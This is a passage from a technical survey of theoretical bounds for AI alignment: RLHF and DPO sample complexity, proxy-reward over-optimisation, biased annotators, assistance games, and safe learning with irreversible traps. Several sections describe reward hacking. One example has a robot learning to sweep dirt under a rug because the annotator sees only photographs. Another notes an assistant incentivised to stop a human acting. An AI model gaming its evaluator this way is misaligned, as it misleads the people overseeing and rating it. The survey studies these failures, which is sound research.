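where C\* is the comparator's coverage coefficient, V limits the size of the reward differences that the policies imply, and L is the logarithm of the number of candidate policies divided by δ. The first term is the ordinary error from limited data. The second is the reward lost by staying near the starting model even when the learned reward is right. The last is the loss from over-optimisation, which means exploiting errors in the learned reward until the true reward falls. A larger β raises the second term and lowers the last. With the best choice of β, the whole bound shrinks like √(C\*/n). The comparable bound for DPO depends on the worst coverage of any policy the model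 might learn.

For a real language model, the number of comparisons needed is still enormous. A network with a billion 16-bit weights has 2 to the power of 16 billion possible settings, so L is about 1.1 × 10¹⁰. With R = 1, V = 2, C\* = 2 and a hidden constant of 1, the first term falls below 0.1 only after about 5 × 10¹⁴ comparisons. Counting every setting of the weights as a separate policy is crude, and a better measure of complexity could greatly reduce this number.

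Huang and colleagues illustrate how KL regularisation can fail with a safe answer worth 0.5, which the starting model gives half the time, and two rare answers, which it gives with probability 1/(2n) each. One rare answer is worth 1 and the other 0. The n comparisons often include neither, so the learner can't tell from the data which is which. If it guesses wrong, with n = 10,000 and β = 0.054, DPO gives the worthless answer half the time, and its expected value is 0.25 below that of the safe answer. Doubling β would cut this gap to about 0.01, so the example doesn't show that KL regularisation fails for every β. To show that, Huang and colleagues use a more elaborate construction, in which a β large enough to prevent over-optimisation loses too much reward elsewhere.

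The simple example helps explain why DPO can make both the preferred and the rejected answers less probable, as several researchers have observed in practice. If β is below 0.054 in the example, every answer in the data loses some probability to the rare answer that nobody has judged.

These bounds also assume the Bradley–Terry model is true. If people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no reward fits their choices. Huang and colleagues prove that for general preferences of this kind, covering the comparator alone is no longer enough for a guarantee.

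### Rewards that correlate with the true one

*Correlated Proxies* (2024), by Cassidy Laidlaw, Shivam Singhal and Anca Dragan, makes a weaker assumption: the learned reward, or proxy, only has to correlate with the true reward on the behaviour of a base policy, such as the starting model or typical human drivers. In one example, the proxy is the average speed of traffic and the true reward depends on commute times. The paper defines reward hacking as what happens when a policy optimised for such a proxy earns less true reward than the base policy.

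The correlation ρ leads to a lower bound on the improvement over the base policy. With both gains in standard deviations of their own reward under the base policy,

true gain ≥ (proxy gain − √((1 − ρ²) × χ²))/ρ

where χ² is the coverage coefficient minus 1. The proof splits the proxy into a multiple of the true reward and a remainder that is uncorrelated with it. The square root is the most that the remainder can add to the proxy gain. Suppose ρ is 0.9 and χ² is 4. A proxy gain of 1.8 then guarantees a true gain of at least 1.03. For the policy that always gives the rare answer, χ² is 9,999 and the bound subtracts 44 standard deviations, so it is vacuous.

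Designers can estimate ρ if they can measure the true reward on a sample of the base policy's behaviour, for example by having experts examine a few hundred cases closely. Calculating a STARC distance would require the true reward everywhere. For a robot whose actions affect later states, the coefficient compares how often the two policies make each move in each state, which is harder to estimate than the probability of a single answer.

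### Faster rates and their comparators

Several results from 2025 and 2026 seem to need much less data. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) proves that, with a KL penalty, the number of comparisons can grow as 1/ε, whereas most earlier bounds grow as 1/ε². For ε = 0.01, with constants of 1, that is 100 comparisons instead of 10,000. The learner can also optimise the plain estimate, without pessimism. When it keeps collecting comparisons as it learns, its regret grows only logarithmically with time.

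This doesn't contradict the four-routine example, because the gap here is in the penalised objective. That objective is flat near its maximum, so a small error in the reward causes a loss proportional to the square of the error. But the comparator also gives up reward to stay near the starting model. Measured by reward alone, the gap can be larger by up to β times the KL divergence of the best policy from the starting model. If the starting model gives the best answer 1% of the time, that divergence is 4.6. With β = 0.05, the gap can then be larger by up to 0.05 × 4.6 = 0.23, and more data doesn't reduce this extra amount.

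*Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026) proves a stronger result: total regret can stay below a fixed limit forever. Under its conditions, acting on a wrong reward causes either no regret or at least some minimum amount, so the learner can eventually rule out every mistake that causes regret. The limit may be very large if that minimum is tiny. The logarithmic regret bound for UCRL2 relies on a similar minimum.

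For learners that can't collect new comparisons, *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF* (2026) proves a gap of order 1/√n that doesn't depend on the number of features. It assumes a linear reward and data that cover the features well. The coverage assumption can make the bound depend on the number of features indirectly. If the features have a limited total size, data spread evenly over d directions cover each one only in proportion to 1/d. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) proves a lower bound for every method that uses only comparisons sampled from the starting model, and this bound depends on both coverage and dimension. A learner can avoid this limit by collecting new comparisons of the current model's answers. In the example above, if the model started to give the rare answer often, people would soon be judging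 that answer.

### When annotators are wrong

More comparisons reduce the effect of random errors in people's choices, but not of consistent ones. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) cites evidence that human ratings over-reward stylistic features such as assertiveness. A reward model fitted to such ratings also over-rewards assertiveness, and all the bounds above then limit the gap as measured by the raters' apparent reward. The paper's method chooses a policy with low worst-case regret across a range of possible rewards, because planning for the worst-case value can be too cautious. This protects people only if the true reward is within that range.

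*Murphys Laws of AI Alignment* (2025) studies feedback that is biased by an amount ε on a fixed share of prompts. Two different true rewards can then produce such similar feedback that a learner with limited data can't tell them apart. A comparison on a biased prompt provides information of order ε² about which reward is true. If ε is 0.1 and 1% of prompts are biased, a comparison on a biased prompt provides about 1/100 of a unit of information, and one on a random prompt provides about 1/10,000 on average. The paper proves that an oracle which identifies the biased prompts solves the problem, because the learner can then concentrate its questions there, though in practice this requires someone to know where the annotators go wrong.

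Learners often pool comparisons from several sources, such as experts, crowd workers and other models. *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* (2026) proves that a standard optimistic algorithm can have needlessly high regret if it treats every source as ideal.

Annotators may also be wrong about the agent. Someone who judges a single step has to guess what the agent will do next. For example, a resident who doesn't know the robot can cook may prefer that it stay away from the stove. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) bounds how much such mistaken beliefs reduce the trained policy's reward. In the simplest case, an annotator overrates one action in one state by δ. The trained policy switches to this action only if its value was within δ of the best action's, so the switch lowers the value in that state by at most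 δ, as a correctly informed annotator would measure it.

The error can be much larger if the annotator sees only part of what happened. Suppose the resident compares photographs of the floor after each cleaning. Sweeping dirt under the rug and removing it give identical photographs, so the resident chooses each half the time, and maximum likelihood gives both the same reward. This happens even if coverage is perfect, with thousands of comparisons for both routines. If sweeping dirt under the rug is slightly quicker and the resident prefers quick results, the robot learns to sweep it there, and the gap is 60 points, as in the earlier rug example.

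### Measurements of over-optimisation

Researchers studying over-optimisation need to know the true reward, so they usually replace people with a "gold" reward model and treat its scores as the truth. They train a proxy on the gold model's comparisons, optimise a language model against the proxy and track the gold score. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton introduced this design in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), where the gold score at first rose in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence, then fell.

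*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same shape for DPO and similar methods, using GPT-4's judgements in place of a gold model. The curve d(α − β log d), where d is the square root of the KL divergence and α and β are fitted constants, had half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. On this curve, the gain returns to zero when d is 2.7 times its value at the peak. But a quadratic in d fitted about as well, so the exact formula is uncertain.

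Neither study explained how the peak depends on the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, address this with a theory and an experiment. In the theory, the true rewards of possible answers are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A policy with a KL divergence of at most K, trained on M comparisons, then improves on the starting model by at most

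σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

where p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Even with p = 1, the data limit the gain to 3.8σ for 600 comparisons, 5.2σ for 300,000 and 5.6σ for 3 million. They also prove that a suitable choice of comparisons reaches this order of growth, and conclude that the KL budget should grow with the logarithm of M.

In the experiment, a gold model with 70 billion parameters judged up to 300,000 pairs of answers from a smaller model. The researchers trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. For each of 128 new prompts, they sampled 8,192 answers and selected the one the proxy scored highest among N of them, for various N. For the smallest proxy, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the best gold score, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M.

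The results clearly rule out growth in proportion to M or √M, but they distinguish less clearly between √(log M) and log M. Log M explained 99.0% of the variation, and it fit slightly better than √(log M) when the researchers added noise that reversed a third of the labels. Without noise, √(log M) fit significantly better for the two larger proxies. Each fit had two free constants, so the experiment tested the shape of the growth and not the size of the limit.

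The theory explains why the gain levels off, but not why it falls. In the theory, the proxy is the average true reward given the data, so the policy's expected true reward always equals its expected proxy reward, and optimising the proxy harder can't lower the expected true reward. The fall that Gao and colleagues measured requires a proxy that gives its highest-scoring answers more reward than they deserve, which can happen when the proxy is fitted by maximum likelihood.

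Choosing the best of 8,192 answers has a KL divergence of only 8.0 but a coverage coefficient of about 4,096, so the inequality that Huang and colleagues use allows the typical error to grow by a factor of 64. Proxies that still improve the gold score at this level of selection probably have errors spread across many answers, unlike the single error in the rare-answer example.

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) tracks gold scores for reward models that write out their judgements. Its records of KL divergence are incomplete and it doesn't fit a law to its plots, so its results don't yet confirm or correct the earlier curves.

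In these experiments, the true reward is by definition the gold model's score. If the gold model gives higher scores to assertive answers, a policy that becomes more assertive counts as an improvement.

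## Bounds when human and machine learn together

Methods that learn from demonstrations and comparisons treat the resident as a source of data. The resident cleans the kitchen or picks the better of two plans, and the robot works out what this implies. But a resident who knows the robot is watching can also teach. They might make coffee slowly, show the robot where the spare beans are and explain what to do if someone leaves the pot on the hotplate. The robot's performance then depends partly on how well the resident teaches, so a bound has to cover both the robot's learning and the resident's teaching.

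### The assistance game

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models this situation as a game, now usually called an assistance game. A human and a robot act in the same environment and always receive the same reward. The reward depends on a parameter θ (theta), such as how much the resident values quiet compared with cleanliness. Only the human knows θ, but both know how likely each value was at the start. The robot's goal is to maximise the human's reward without copying the human's desires, so a robot that learns that its owner wants coffee makes some for the owner but doesn't want any itself.

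Since the reward is shared, the human has a reason to teach and the robot has a reason to learn, without anyone adding a separate reward for either. In one of the paper's examples, a human and a robot make paperclips and staples. Each paperclip is worth θ and each staple 1 − θ. The human goes first and can make two items in total. The robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. It assumes that the human simply took the most valuable action, as many methods of learning from demonstrations do. If θ is 0.49, the human's choice has these consequences:

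| Human makes | Value | Robot then makes | Value | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.90 | 46.92 |
| 1 of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50.00 | 51.00 |

Two staples would be the better choice if the robot weren't watching. But the robot would conclude that the human clearly prefers staples and would make far too many. By giving up 0.02, the human gains 4.1 from the robot's better choice. The same reasoning applies whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or about 0.45 and 0.55. Demonstrating the best action is therefore not always the best way to teach, even when the robot expects the human to demonstrate it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also tested this in a simulated navigation task with 500 random rewards per condition. The robot lost less reward after demonstrations designed to teach than after demonstrations designed only to earn the most reward.

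The robot has to interpret each action in light of everything the human might have done instead. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) describes this dependence on the human's whole policy as a distinctive feature of assistance games. For example, choosing two staples is evidence that θ is below 0.5 if the human isn't trying to teach, and below about 0.45 if they are.

The comparator also changes to the best pair of policies, one for the human and one for the robot, so the gap includes value lost because the human signals badly. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that finding this pair reduces to solving a single-agent POMDP, in which a coordinator chooses both policies before the human learns θ. Solving a POMDP is still hard, but it is much easier than the general problem of two agents with private information. They point out that nobody can program a real person to follow the coordinator's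 policy, and they leave open how two independent learners could arrive at a good pair.

### The repeated game

Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, give the first efficient learning algorithms with a proven bound for a repeated version of the game. Russell is one of the co-authors. Before play begins, something outside the game fixes a sequence of T wishes. Each round then has three steps:

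1. The human sees the current wish and takes an action.
2. The assistant sees this action but not the wish, and responds with an action of its own.
3. Both receive the same reward, between 0 and 1, which depends on the wish and the two actions.

The human can work out what any other pair of actions would have earned. The assistant sees only the reward it received.

Suppose a resident has lost their voice and communicates with a bell. Each minute they want tea, an open window or the radio, and they can ring once or twice. The robot earns 1 if it grants the wish and 0 otherwise, but it can distinguish only two of the three wishes. If all three are equally common, the best pair might use one ring for tea and two for the window, and would grant two thirds of the wishes. A third signal would raise the comparator's value to 1.

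For a fraction α between 0 and 1, the α-assistance regret is

α × (highest total reward of any fixed pair of policies on the same wishes) − (total reward actually earned).

The algorithms have sublinear expected regret for α = 1 − 1/e, or about 63%. In the bell example, the guaranteed average reward approaches 0.63 × 2/3, or about 0.42. A robot that ignores the bell and always makes tea already earns 0.33.

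### From pairs of policies to a table of responses

The number of possible pairs grows exponentially. With 100 wishes, 10 signals and 20 robot actions, there are 10¹⁰⁰ ways to assign signals to wishes and 20¹⁰ ways to assign robot actions to signals. The proof removes the need to search through the assignments of signals to wishes. Once the robot's responses are fixed, the human's best policy is to pick the signal that leads to the highest reward for each wish. The remaining problem is to find the best table of responses, with one robot action for each signal.

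The 20¹⁰ remaining tables are still too many to check one by one, but their value has a helpful property called submodularity, or diminishing returns. An entry never adds more value to a larger table than to a smaller one contained in it. In the bell example, adding "one ring means tea" to an empty table raises its value from 0 to 1/3. Adding "two rings means tea" then adds nothing, since the human can already ask the robot for tea.

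Efficient methods exist for maximising submodular functions approximately. The method used here first lets each signal have a mixture of actions, such as half tea and half window. It treats a wish as fully served if the weights on suitable actions add up to 1 across the signals. This makes the problem smooth enough for standard optimisation. The method then picks one action for each signal at random, using the weights as probabilities.

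The 63% comes from the last step. Suppose tea has a weight of 1/k on each of k signals, so the weights add up to 1. If the method picks each signal's action independently, the chance that at least one signal means tea is 1 − (1 − 1/k)ᵏ. This is 75% for two signals and 65% for ten, and it falls towards 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, as k grows.

### Planning, switching and keeping up

So far, a single planner has chosen both policies. In the actual game, the human runs this planner privately. In each round, they send the signal that the current plan assigns to their wish, even if the robot hasn't yet learned what the signal means. The robot keeps a separate learning algorithm for each signal and uses the rewards to adjust its responses.

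Ananthakrishnan and colleagues show that the regret of this arrangement satisfies

regret ≤ planner's regret + robot's tracking regret + δT.

Tracking regret compares the robot with a table of responses that changes from time to time, rather than with a fixed one. It has to allow for as many changes as the planner makes to its plan, and δ is the probability that the planner exceeds the assumed limit on changes. The proof adds and subtracts the reward the pair would have earned if the robot had always followed the current plan. This splits the gap into the planner's regret and the reward lost because the robot takes time to catch up.

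This prevents two learners with zero regret from staying stuck on a poor convention. The human doesn't adapt to the robot's habits, so the robot has to learn the human's plan. But the robot has to learn again each time the plan changes, so the planning algorithm tends to keep its current mixture. It also reuses the same random numbers whenever it turns a mixture into a definite table, so the same mixture always gives the same table.

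The planner then has regret of order √T and changes its plan about √T times, ignoring logarithms. With p changes, the robot's tracking regret is of order √(T × p). Setting p to √T gives an overall rate of T^(3/4).

Regret can grow more slowly if the human and robot agree in advance on a code for tables of responses. They also choose a random sequence of signals that means "new plan". When the plan changes, the human sends this sequence and then the code for the new table. In the bell example with a million rounds, the sequence has 40 signals, and the code needs 4 because there are nine possible tables. The chance that the sequence ever appears by accident during ordinary play is less than one in a million. The robot no longer has to learn by trial and error, so the number of rounds lost to each change grows only logarithmically with T, and the total regret is of order √T.

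The table applies both bounds to the bell example at one round per minute, with the unknown constants set to 1. The last column shows when the guaranteed average reward first rises above zero.

| Version | Growth of regret | Guarantee exceeds zero after |
|---|---|---|
| No agreed code | T^(3/4) | 9 billion rounds (17,000 years) |
| Agreed code | √T | 11 million rounds (20 years) |

Even with the code, the guarantee takes about 1,100 years to exceed the 0.33 that a robot earns by always making tea. These are worst-case bounds, and Ananthakrishnan and colleagues say their dependence on the number of actions may be loose.

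The paper describes the √T rate as optimal up to logarithms, but its lower bound is for α = 1. In the proof, the robot must predict a coin that is very slightly biased. Guessing at random earns 0.5 per round on average, while 63% of the best possible reward is about 0.32. The example therefore doesn't prove that regret against the 63% standard must grow as fast as √T.

### Why efficient algorithms stop at 63%

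A better fraction would require solving a problem called maximum coverage. Suppose a resident has ten buttons and the robot has 50 routines, each of which satisfies some of 200 possible wishes. The best table assigns the buttons to the ten routines that together satisfy the most wishes. Uriel Feige proved in 1998 that it is NP-hard to distinguish cases where some choice of routines satisfies every wish from cases where every choice satisfies at most slightly more than 63% of them.

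We could tell these cases apart using a learning algorithm with a better guarantee, by running it on random wishes for long enough to make its average regret small and then checking whether any table it used covers clearly more than 63%. So no efficient algorithm can have sublinear regret for any α above 1 − 1/e unless RP = NP. RP is the class of problems for which some fast randomised algorithm never wrongly answers "yes" and finds a true "yes" with at least some fixed probability. More exactly, the theorem rules out regret that grows polynomially with the size of the game and at most as fast as T^(1 − δ) for some fixed δ > 0.

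The limit doesn't apply to small games. The planner for the bell could compare all nine tables, and the inequality above also holds with α = 1, so the pair could approach the full two thirds. For large games, the 63%, like the 7/8 limit for the robot that sets switches for unknown guests, is relative to an optimum that may take too long to compute. It therefore doesn't show how close the algorithms come to the best pair that a real machine could find, which is the comparison in Russell's theorem.

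The bounds are also on expected regret. A version with a stated failure probability would need a further argument.

### What the proof asks of the robot and the human

Without an agreed code, the robot has to observe the true reward after every round, and this assumption rules out reward error. If the robot sees ratings instead, errors in them can add to the gap, just as they do for a robot that learns alone.

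With the agreed code, the robot doesn't need to see any rewards, because it follows the table the human sends. The human then has to know the value of every robot action for every wish, including actions the robot has never tried.

The human also has to run the planning algorithm, which samples from a complicated probability distribution with one dimension for every combination of signal and robot action. No resident could do this in their head. A phone could, but it would need to know each wish, and could then usually send the wish straight to the robot. If the resident follows fixed habits instead, the robot can learn the best response to those habits, but the result may be far worse than with the best pair of strategies. For example, if the resident rings once for everything, the robot can fulfil only a third of the wishes.

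Each round is also separate from the others, so an open window doesn't make the room colder in the next round. The robot has no private information that the human needs. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues leave longer interactions with a fixed preference and robots with private information to future work.

The model also has only one human. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) studies robots that serve several people with different preferences, who may have a reason to mislead the robot. For example, if the robot sets the thermostat to the average of what two residents seem to want, one who wants 20 degrees might act as if they wanted 22 to offset a partner who wants 18. In the paper's game, people show their preferences through choices that affect their own reward, so exaggerating lowers that reward and they have less incentive to mislead.

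### Wishes that respond to the machine

The bounds assume that the wishes don't depend on what the human or robot does. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that this assumption is necessary in the worst case. In the bell example, if an adversary chooses each wish after seeing everything that has happened so far, any pair of learning algorithms has an expected regret of at least T/6 against the best fixed pair.

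The adversary can always find a wish that the robot will grant with probability at most 1/2. If the robot would grant tea and the window each with probability above 1/2, each must have a signal that the robot interprets correctly more than half the time. These must be different signals, and there are only two, so the robot interprets either one as a request for the radio less than half the time. The adversary therefore chooses the radio. Over T rounds, the pair grants at most T/2 wishes on average, while the best fixed table, chosen afterwards, always grants at least 2T/3.

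This argument compares the pair with the full value of the best table. It doesn't rule out the 63% guarantee in the bell example, because 0.42 is less than 1/2, but it does rule it out in slightly larger games. With five wishes and four signals, the best table grants at least 80% of the wishes, and 63% of that is just above 1/2. With 100 wishes and 99 signals, the pair falls short of 63% of the best table's value by at least 0.12 per round.

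A real resident is unlikely to want whatever the robot is worst at understanding. But what the robot does still affects what they want, since someone who has just had tea is less likely to want more. The impossibility proof doesn't show that learning fails in such ordinary cases, but the positive theorems don't cover them either.

### AssistanceZero

In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) study a much larger assistance game but don't prove a bound. In a version of the game Minecraft, a person builds a house from a plan that the assistant can't see. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible plans and over 20,000 possible actions per step. The algorithms by Ananthakrishnan and colleagues would be too slow at this scale, because their running time grows with the number of wishes.

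AssistanceZero trains a neural network to predict the person's plan and next actions from what has happened so far, then uses these predictions to search for helpful actions. During training, the assistant works with a simulated human, and the reward comes from the true plan. With real people, the assistant observes only their actions.

The quality of the simulated human matters. After three minutes, real people had completed 25% of a house. A simulated human trained to maximise reward had completed 79%, and one trained to imitate recorded players had completed 9%. Laidlaw and colleagues got 26% by combining imitation with planning, and used that model to train the assistant for their study with real people.

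In an earlier test with an imitation model, AssistanceZero reduced the blocks the simulated human had to place or break, from 200 to 158. It built 27% of the house, while the best version of PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, built only 7%. That version received reward only for its own actions. Laidlaw and colleagues warn that such a reward could be dangerous because it might encourage an assistant to stop the human from acting.

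Real participants rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate a human helper and 4.0 for an expert human. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than when building alone. These results are good evidence that an assistant can infer complicated goals from behaviour. The expert's higher rating shows that there is room for improvement, but not how much, because nobody knows what the best possible pair of human and assistant would achieve. AssistanceZero is also trained to find the best response to one fixed model of a human, so there is no guarantee for people who behave differently or who change their behaviour as they get used to it.

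### Learning to use a machine's advice

Sometimes only the person learns. *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2026) studies a person who makes repeated yes-or-no decisions with advice from a fixed AI system. For example, a resident decides each morning whether to hang the washing outside. They look at the sky and estimate how likely rain is, and then the robot reports its own estimate. Whatever they decide, they later find out whether it rained.

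The comparator is the best rule for making decisions based on the resident's confidence and the robot's. If the resident has H levels of confidence and the robot has B, there are H × B combinations, and in general the resident has to learn the right decision for each one separately. The paper proves that any learner then has worst-case expected regret of at least order √(HBT) after T decisions.

The regret can be lower if the two kinds of confidence are aligned, meaning that rain never becomes less likely when either the resident or the robot becomes more confident of it. For each level of their own confidence, the resident then needs to learn only one cut-off for the robot's estimate. A simple algorithm that does this has expected regret of order √(HT log T), however many levels the robot uses.

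With four levels of human confidence, 100 levels for the machine, 10,000 decisions and constants set to 1, the lower bound without alignment is 0.2 per decision, and the upper bound with alignment is 0.06. If the machine has only ten levels, both bounds are about 0.06, so they show a clear benefit only when the machine gives fine-grained estimates. A second theorem improves the rate to √(T log T) when the number of human levels is small enough relative to T.

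Corvelo Benz and colleagues tested the algorithms on recorded decisions from two studies. In one, 703 people predicted the outcome of a card game, and in the other, 471 people did tasks such as recognising sarcasm. Alignment wasn't perfect in either study, but in every group and task except one, the cut-off method had lower regret than learning each combination separately. The exception involved guessing people's incomes from census data, where the chance of a high income didn't rise steadily with the AI's confidence. Algorithms did the learning in these tests, so the results don't show how quickly people would learn.

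The bound also requires feedback after every decision, but a resident who throws away milk because the robot rates it as probably sour may never find out whether it was sour. And the bound assumes that the robot's estimates keep the same meaning, so a software update could invalidate the cut-offs the resident has learned.

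## Bounds when mistakes cannot be undone

Most of the bounds so far assume that the learner can recover from its mistakes, as a resident who hangs the washing out just before it rains can dry it the next day. They need this assumption because the learner finds out what an action does by trying it. If a robot burns the house down, it can't use what it learned to recover the loss. A state from which lost value can never be recovered is called a trap, and the usual guarantees fail if even one trap is possible.

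### Heaven or Hell

Suppose the robot starts work in a house with two unmarked valves and has to open one. One valve turns on the heating, and the robot earns a reward of 1 every minute from then on. The other floods the house beyond repair, and the robot earns 0 every minute after that. In an otherwise identical house, the valves are swapped. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) call this the "Heaven or Hell" problem in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*.

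If the robot opens the left valve with probability p, its expected regret over T minutes is about pT in one house and (1 − p)T in the other. These add up to T, so in at least one of the houses the regret is T/2 or more and grows linearly with time. If an unheated house earns 0.5 per minute, leaving both valves closed doesn't help, because the regret is then T/2 in both houses.

The argument resembles the mirror-image proof by Everitt and colleagues, except that here the feedback is correct but comes too late, because the robot can't tell the houses apart until it has opened a valve. Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, uses a similar pair of environments to show that no algorithm can have sublinear regret in both.

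Standard bounds avoid the problem in one of three ways:

- They assume resets. Someone restores the house at the start of each episode, so a flood costs one episode at most.
- They assume that every mistake is recoverable. UCRL2, for example, needs a finite diameter, which rules out traps.
- They measure regret only from the present state, so damage already done doesn't count.

The third approach permits behaviour that a safety guarantee should rule out. Kosoy points out that algorithms with sublinear regret in this sense, for sufficiently general classes of environments, eventually enter every trap they encounter. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, prove a related theorem about agents whose value, measured from wherever they are, approaches the best possible value in every computable environment. They assume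 the true environment never offers near-maximal reward forever. With probability 1, such an agent then either causes any given event or loses the ability to cause it. If the event is the agent's destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or "incapacitated".

The reason is that the agent can never stop experimenting. However much it has seen, an untested sequence of actions leads to something better in some computable environment, and the agent has to do well in that environment too. If each experiment has a 1% chance of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving a thousand of them is about 1 in 23,000.

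To avoid traps, a robot therefore needs to learn about them from a source other than its own trials. Its designers can list the traps in advance if they know them all, and otherwise the robot can ask someone.

### Delegating to a sane advisor

Kosoy proves a regret bound for a robot that can hand any decision to an advisor, who then acts in its place. The robot sees what the advisor did and what happened next. It starts with N hypotheses, one of which is true. Each hypothesis describes what actions do and how the advisor behaves. The robot also knows the reward for every state.

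The advisor has to be "sane", which means two things:

- The advisor never takes an action that destroys long-term value, and so never enters a trap.
- In every state, the advisor takes an optimal action with probability greater than some fixed ε.

The algorithm divides time into intervals and works as follows:

1. At the start of an interval, the robot picks a hypothesis at random, in proportion to its current probability, and adopts the best policy for it.
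2. Before each action, the robot checks whether every remaining hypothesis gives the advisor some chance of taking that action in that state. If so, the action is safe as long as the true hypothesis is still on the list, since a sane advisor takes only safe actions. The robot goes ahead.
3. If any remaining hypothesis gives the advisor no chance of taking the action, the robot delegates.
4. The robot updates the probabilities after each step and discards any hypothesis whose probability has fallen below a threshold η.

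Suppose the robot wants to clean the bath with bleach. Under one hypothesis the resident sometimes does this, and under another the resident never does, perhaps because the fumes would react with something in the drain. The robot delegates to the resident and watches. If the resident uses bleach, the second hypothesis is false. If the resident repeatedly chooses something else, the first becomes less likely. Every delegation therefore gives the robot information about which of N hypotheses is true, and because the total to be learned is limited, the expected number of delegations is at most of the order of ln N/(ηε).

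The last step lets the robot take calculated risks by discarding improbable hypotheses. If it kept them all, it might go on delegating because of a danger that almost certainly doesn't exist. But it may also discard the true hypothesis, with a probability of at most η(N − 1). With ten hypotheses and η = 0.001, this bound is 0.9%.

Kosoy measures regret over the robot's whole discounted future and divides it by the total reward available, so that 1 means losing everything. With suitable settings, this normalised regret is at most

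C × (N⁶ × ln N × (1/ε + A) × (t + 1))^(1/4) × (1 − γ)^(1/4)

where C is a constant, A is the number of actions, γ is the discount factor and t measures the cost of a recoverable mistake. The comparator is the best policy from the starting state, so a robot that enters a trap pays for it in full. As the discount approaches 1 and the robot's horizon lengthens, the regret falls towards zero. If 1 − γ is one in a million, which corresponds to a horizon of about a million steps, the last factor is 0.03. Apart from constants, the number of delegations is then about 32.

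However, the constants are large. With ten hypotheses, four actions, ε = 0.1, t = 10 and C = 1, the bound is 4.3 at this horizon, so it is vacuous. It drops below 1 only for horizons longer than about 350 million steps, or 670 years at one step per minute. Doubling the number of hypotheses roughly triples it.

The robot can do much better than its advisor. Suppose there are four safe ways to dry the washing, one of which earns 1 while the others earn 0.2, and the resident chooses among them at random. The resident is sane by Kosoy's definition but earns only 0.4 on average, as would a robot that always delegated. But the robot can approach 1, because it learns from the resident's choices that all four are safe and from the results which is best. This works only if the advisor sometimes takes the best action, since otherwise the robot has no evidence that the action is safe.

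### Survival probabilities

A finite list of hypotheses that contains the true one is a strong assumption for a real house. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) does not need it. The paper at first sets reward aside and studies only the chance of avoiding a catastrophe, meaning any irreparable harm.

At each step, the robot sees a situation and either chooses an action or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. The payoff is the probability of getting through that step without a catastrophe, given that none has happened so far. Multiplying the payoffs gives the probability of surviving all T steps. The regret is the mentor's survival probability minus the robot's. The robot never observes the payoffs, because in reality one can see whether a catastrophe has happened but not how likely it was.

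When mistakes cannot be undone, a regret bound has to be much stronger than usual. If a robot takes an extra 0.001 risk of destruction at each of T = 1,000,000 steps, these risks add up to 1,000, or √T, which is good by the usual standard. But the robot's chance of surviving is 0.999 to the power of a million, or about 1 in 10⁴³⁴. The total extra risk, not just the average per step, must shrink towards zero as T grows.

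Plaut and colleagues first prove that this is impossible in general for a robot that asks only rarely. Suppose the robot handles hot pans and can either carry a pan or leave it. The pans differ only in temperature, measured on a scale from 0 to 1 that is divided into 10,000 narrow bands. In each band, one action is perfectly safe and the other has a small risk that rises to 1 in 20,000 in the middle of the band. The safe action follows no pattern from band to band, so the robot learns nothing about the next band by asking about this one.

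The mentor knows the safe action everywhere and always survives. Over a million steps, a robot that has asked about only 1,000 of the bands must guess in the other 9,000, and it guesses wrong in about half of them. Its total risk is about 11, and its chance of surviving is roughly 1 in 80,000. As T grows, the worst-case regret of any algorithm that asks the mentor on a vanishing fraction of steps approaches 1, even if the algorithm is given all the temperatures in advance.

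The number of bands has to be between the number of questions and the number of steps. With a million bands, the mistakes would be so small that even a robot that always chose wrongly would have at least a 61% chance of surviving. With only 1,000 bands, the robot could ask about every one.

### Asking when no similar case is known

The proof relies on a mentor whose behaviour has no pattern. Plaut and colleagues therefore assume that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class of limited complexity, such as rules of the form "carry the pan if it is cooler than some limit". They measure complexity in two standard ways. When there are two actions, the VC dimension is the size of the largest set of situations for which the class contains every possible combination of choices. The Littlestone dimension is roughly the number of mistakes the best learner makes in the worst case if it sees the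 right answer after every step.

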